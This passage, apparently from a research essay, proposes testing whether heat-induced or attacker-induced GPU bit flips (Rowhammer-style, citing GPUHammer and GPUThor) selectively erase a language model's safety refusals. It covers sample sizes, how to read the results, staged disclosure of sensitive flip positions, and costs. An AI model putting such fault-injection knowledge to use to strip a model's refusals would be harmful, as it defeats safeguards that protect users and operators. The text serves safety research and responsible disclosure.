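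When the researchers repeat the experiment with ECC on, comparing the weights directly is also safer than relying on the card's error counters. In their GPUThor work, Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

Copying the recorded faults to a healthy card makes a large sample possible, because the researchers need the heated card only long enough to collect faults. They can also load all the flips from one session into the healthy card and compare its responses with those the heated card produced after the flips occurred. If the responses match token for token, the recorded flips explain the behaviour. If they don't, the heated card probably had arithmetic errors as well. Those errors leave nothing to copy, so the researchers would have to study them as they happen, by running the same prompts on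 the heated card and a healthy one.

The experiment could fail if the card shuts down before any bits flip. Lowering the processor's voltage instead would mostly cause arithmetic errors, so it would test a different kind of fault.

### How many faults, and what would the results mean?

The sample size depends mainly on the number of faults, since a thousand prompts sent to one damaged copy still test only one fault. If σ is the standard deviation of the selective loss between copies and *N* the number of copies, the standard error of the average is

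σ / √*N*

In Kaya's experiment, the shifts in Llama's compliance after six random changes to its weights had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If a testbed had the same spread and tested 300 faults, each in a separate copy of the model, the standard error would be about 0.29 points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of about 0.8 points. If none of the 300 copies showed a large selective loss, the true rate of such losses would probably be below 1%.

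Each of the 300 copies would respond to 800 harmful requests and 800 ability questions, for a total of 480,000 responses. At 1,000 responses an hour, that would take 20 days on one card. The two comparison groups would bring the total to 60 days, or 12 days on five cards.

The faults should come from all five cards, because each card has its own weak memory cells. Reloading the model can put different weights in the same weak cells, which damages the model in a new way but gives no new information about the hardware.

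The results would support selective safety loss if, among coherent responses, refusals fell on average by more than ability did, and by more than they did in the group with tiny changes. A few copies with a large loss would also count, even if the average loss were near zero, provided the loss appeared again on new prompts. Retesting is essential because, with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 of 300 copies would look suspicious by chance.

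The result would count against selective loss if the average stayed within a narrow, preset range around zero and no suspicious copy failed again on new prompts. It would also count against selective loss if refusals and ability fell together, however large the fall. But if heat caused only 20 usable faults, or if most of the damaged copies wrote gibberish, the experiment would be inconclusive. Even a clear negative result would apply only to this model, this type of card and faults caused by heat.

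The comparison with software flips would be useful however the faults affected refusals. If both groups behaved alike, researchers could trust cheaper simulations of this kind of fault on other models. If they differed, researchers could use the logs to see what to change in the simulations.

### How much should the researchers release?

Rowhammer researchers already publish working attack code after giving manufacturers time to respond. Lin and colleagues held back the code for GPUHammer until 12 August 2025, about a month after NVIDIA's public notice. The code reproduces the experiments, including the damage to image classifiers, in about three and a half days on an A6000, and comes with a warning not to run it on production systems. The same group has also published code for GPUBreach. They reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business,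 and kept it secret until 25 August at NVIDIA's request.

An embargo helps less with hardware attacks than with a software bug, because it mainly gives operators time to change their settings, and the attack code remains useful against anyone who doesn't. But outsiders could not have checked NVIDIA's original advice to rely on ECC without knowing how the attacks work.

A safety testbed needs far fewer dangerous tools than an attack does. Its faults come from heat or a random number generator, so it doesn't need a way to flip a particular bit in someone else's memory or a program to find the bits that refusals depend on. The sensitive results would be the exact positions of any flips that removed refusals but left the model's abilities intact. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can already retrain it to comply, so they would gain little from knowing these positions. An attacker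 who could flip bits on a company's server running the same model would gain more.

The researchers could publish the type of layer, the bit position and the direction of each such flip, but share the exact weight only with groups that agree to check the result. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete log, a short code that would reveal any later change to it. Other groups could then test the main conclusion by drawing new faults from the published pattern and checking whether they get the same rates. They would still need permission to rerun the most dangerous cases.

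*DejaVu* (2026), a study of memory faults, shows that a partial release can work. Its public code leaves out the programs that control the heaters, because they are proprietary, and marks where users must add their own. According to its documentation, the release can still reproduce all the key results if users have their own heaters and the right test boards.

Raw responses are harder to withhold, since other researchers need them to check the labels. The simplest solution is to choose tests whose safety failures are harmless to publish. For example, an assistant might break a rule against giving medical advice, or an agent might obey a planted instruction in a fictional office. For a smaller set of dangerous requests, the researchers could publish the labels and share the full responses only when asked.

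### What would it cost, and who could do it?

Many universities can afford the computing time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* took about 3,000 GPU-hours, while the main experiment above would need about 1,440 on much cheaper cards. Labelling would cost more, because raters can't read over a million responses. An automatic judge would have to label most of them, with people checking a random sample and every copy that looked suspicious.

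Beam time is a much tighter limit. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used the ChipIR facility in Britain and LANSCE in the United States, and tested each network for at least 24 hours, not counting setup and crash recovery. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles would rarely affect the same run. At that rate, collecting 300 errors in a language model would take at least 300,000 responses. One card generating 1,000 responses an hour would need more than 12 days in the beam. Several cards could share the beam, but many errors would last only one response, too briefly for the researchers to record and test them on a healthy card.

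A long session may also yield very few silent errors. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), which tested an image classifier running on a programmable chip, reports seven interruptions of the operating system or its programs and only one silent failure, in which the classifier gave every picture the same label. The team had saved every prediction in order, along with the system log and power readings, so they could examine that failure in detail. Kučerák and colleagues consider electromagnetic pulses several orders of magnitude cheaper than a neutron beam, but not a substitute where a beam is available.

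Outside researchers can send prompts to closed models but cannot flip a stored bit or read the hardware's logs. The developers could run the same prompts and fault patterns on their own models and publish the resulting rates without releasing any weights. Large open models are also hard to test because they need several data-centre GPUs, and faults in GDDR6 may not resemble those in HBM.

The most useful hardware would be GPUs that have already failed in service. Cloud providers and AI companies own nearly all of them, and usually remove them from use without testing how they affect a model's refusals. A safety test on machines like the 15 that Ma and colleagues used to study training would not need a heater or beam to cause faults, because the machines already have the kind that deployed hardware develops.
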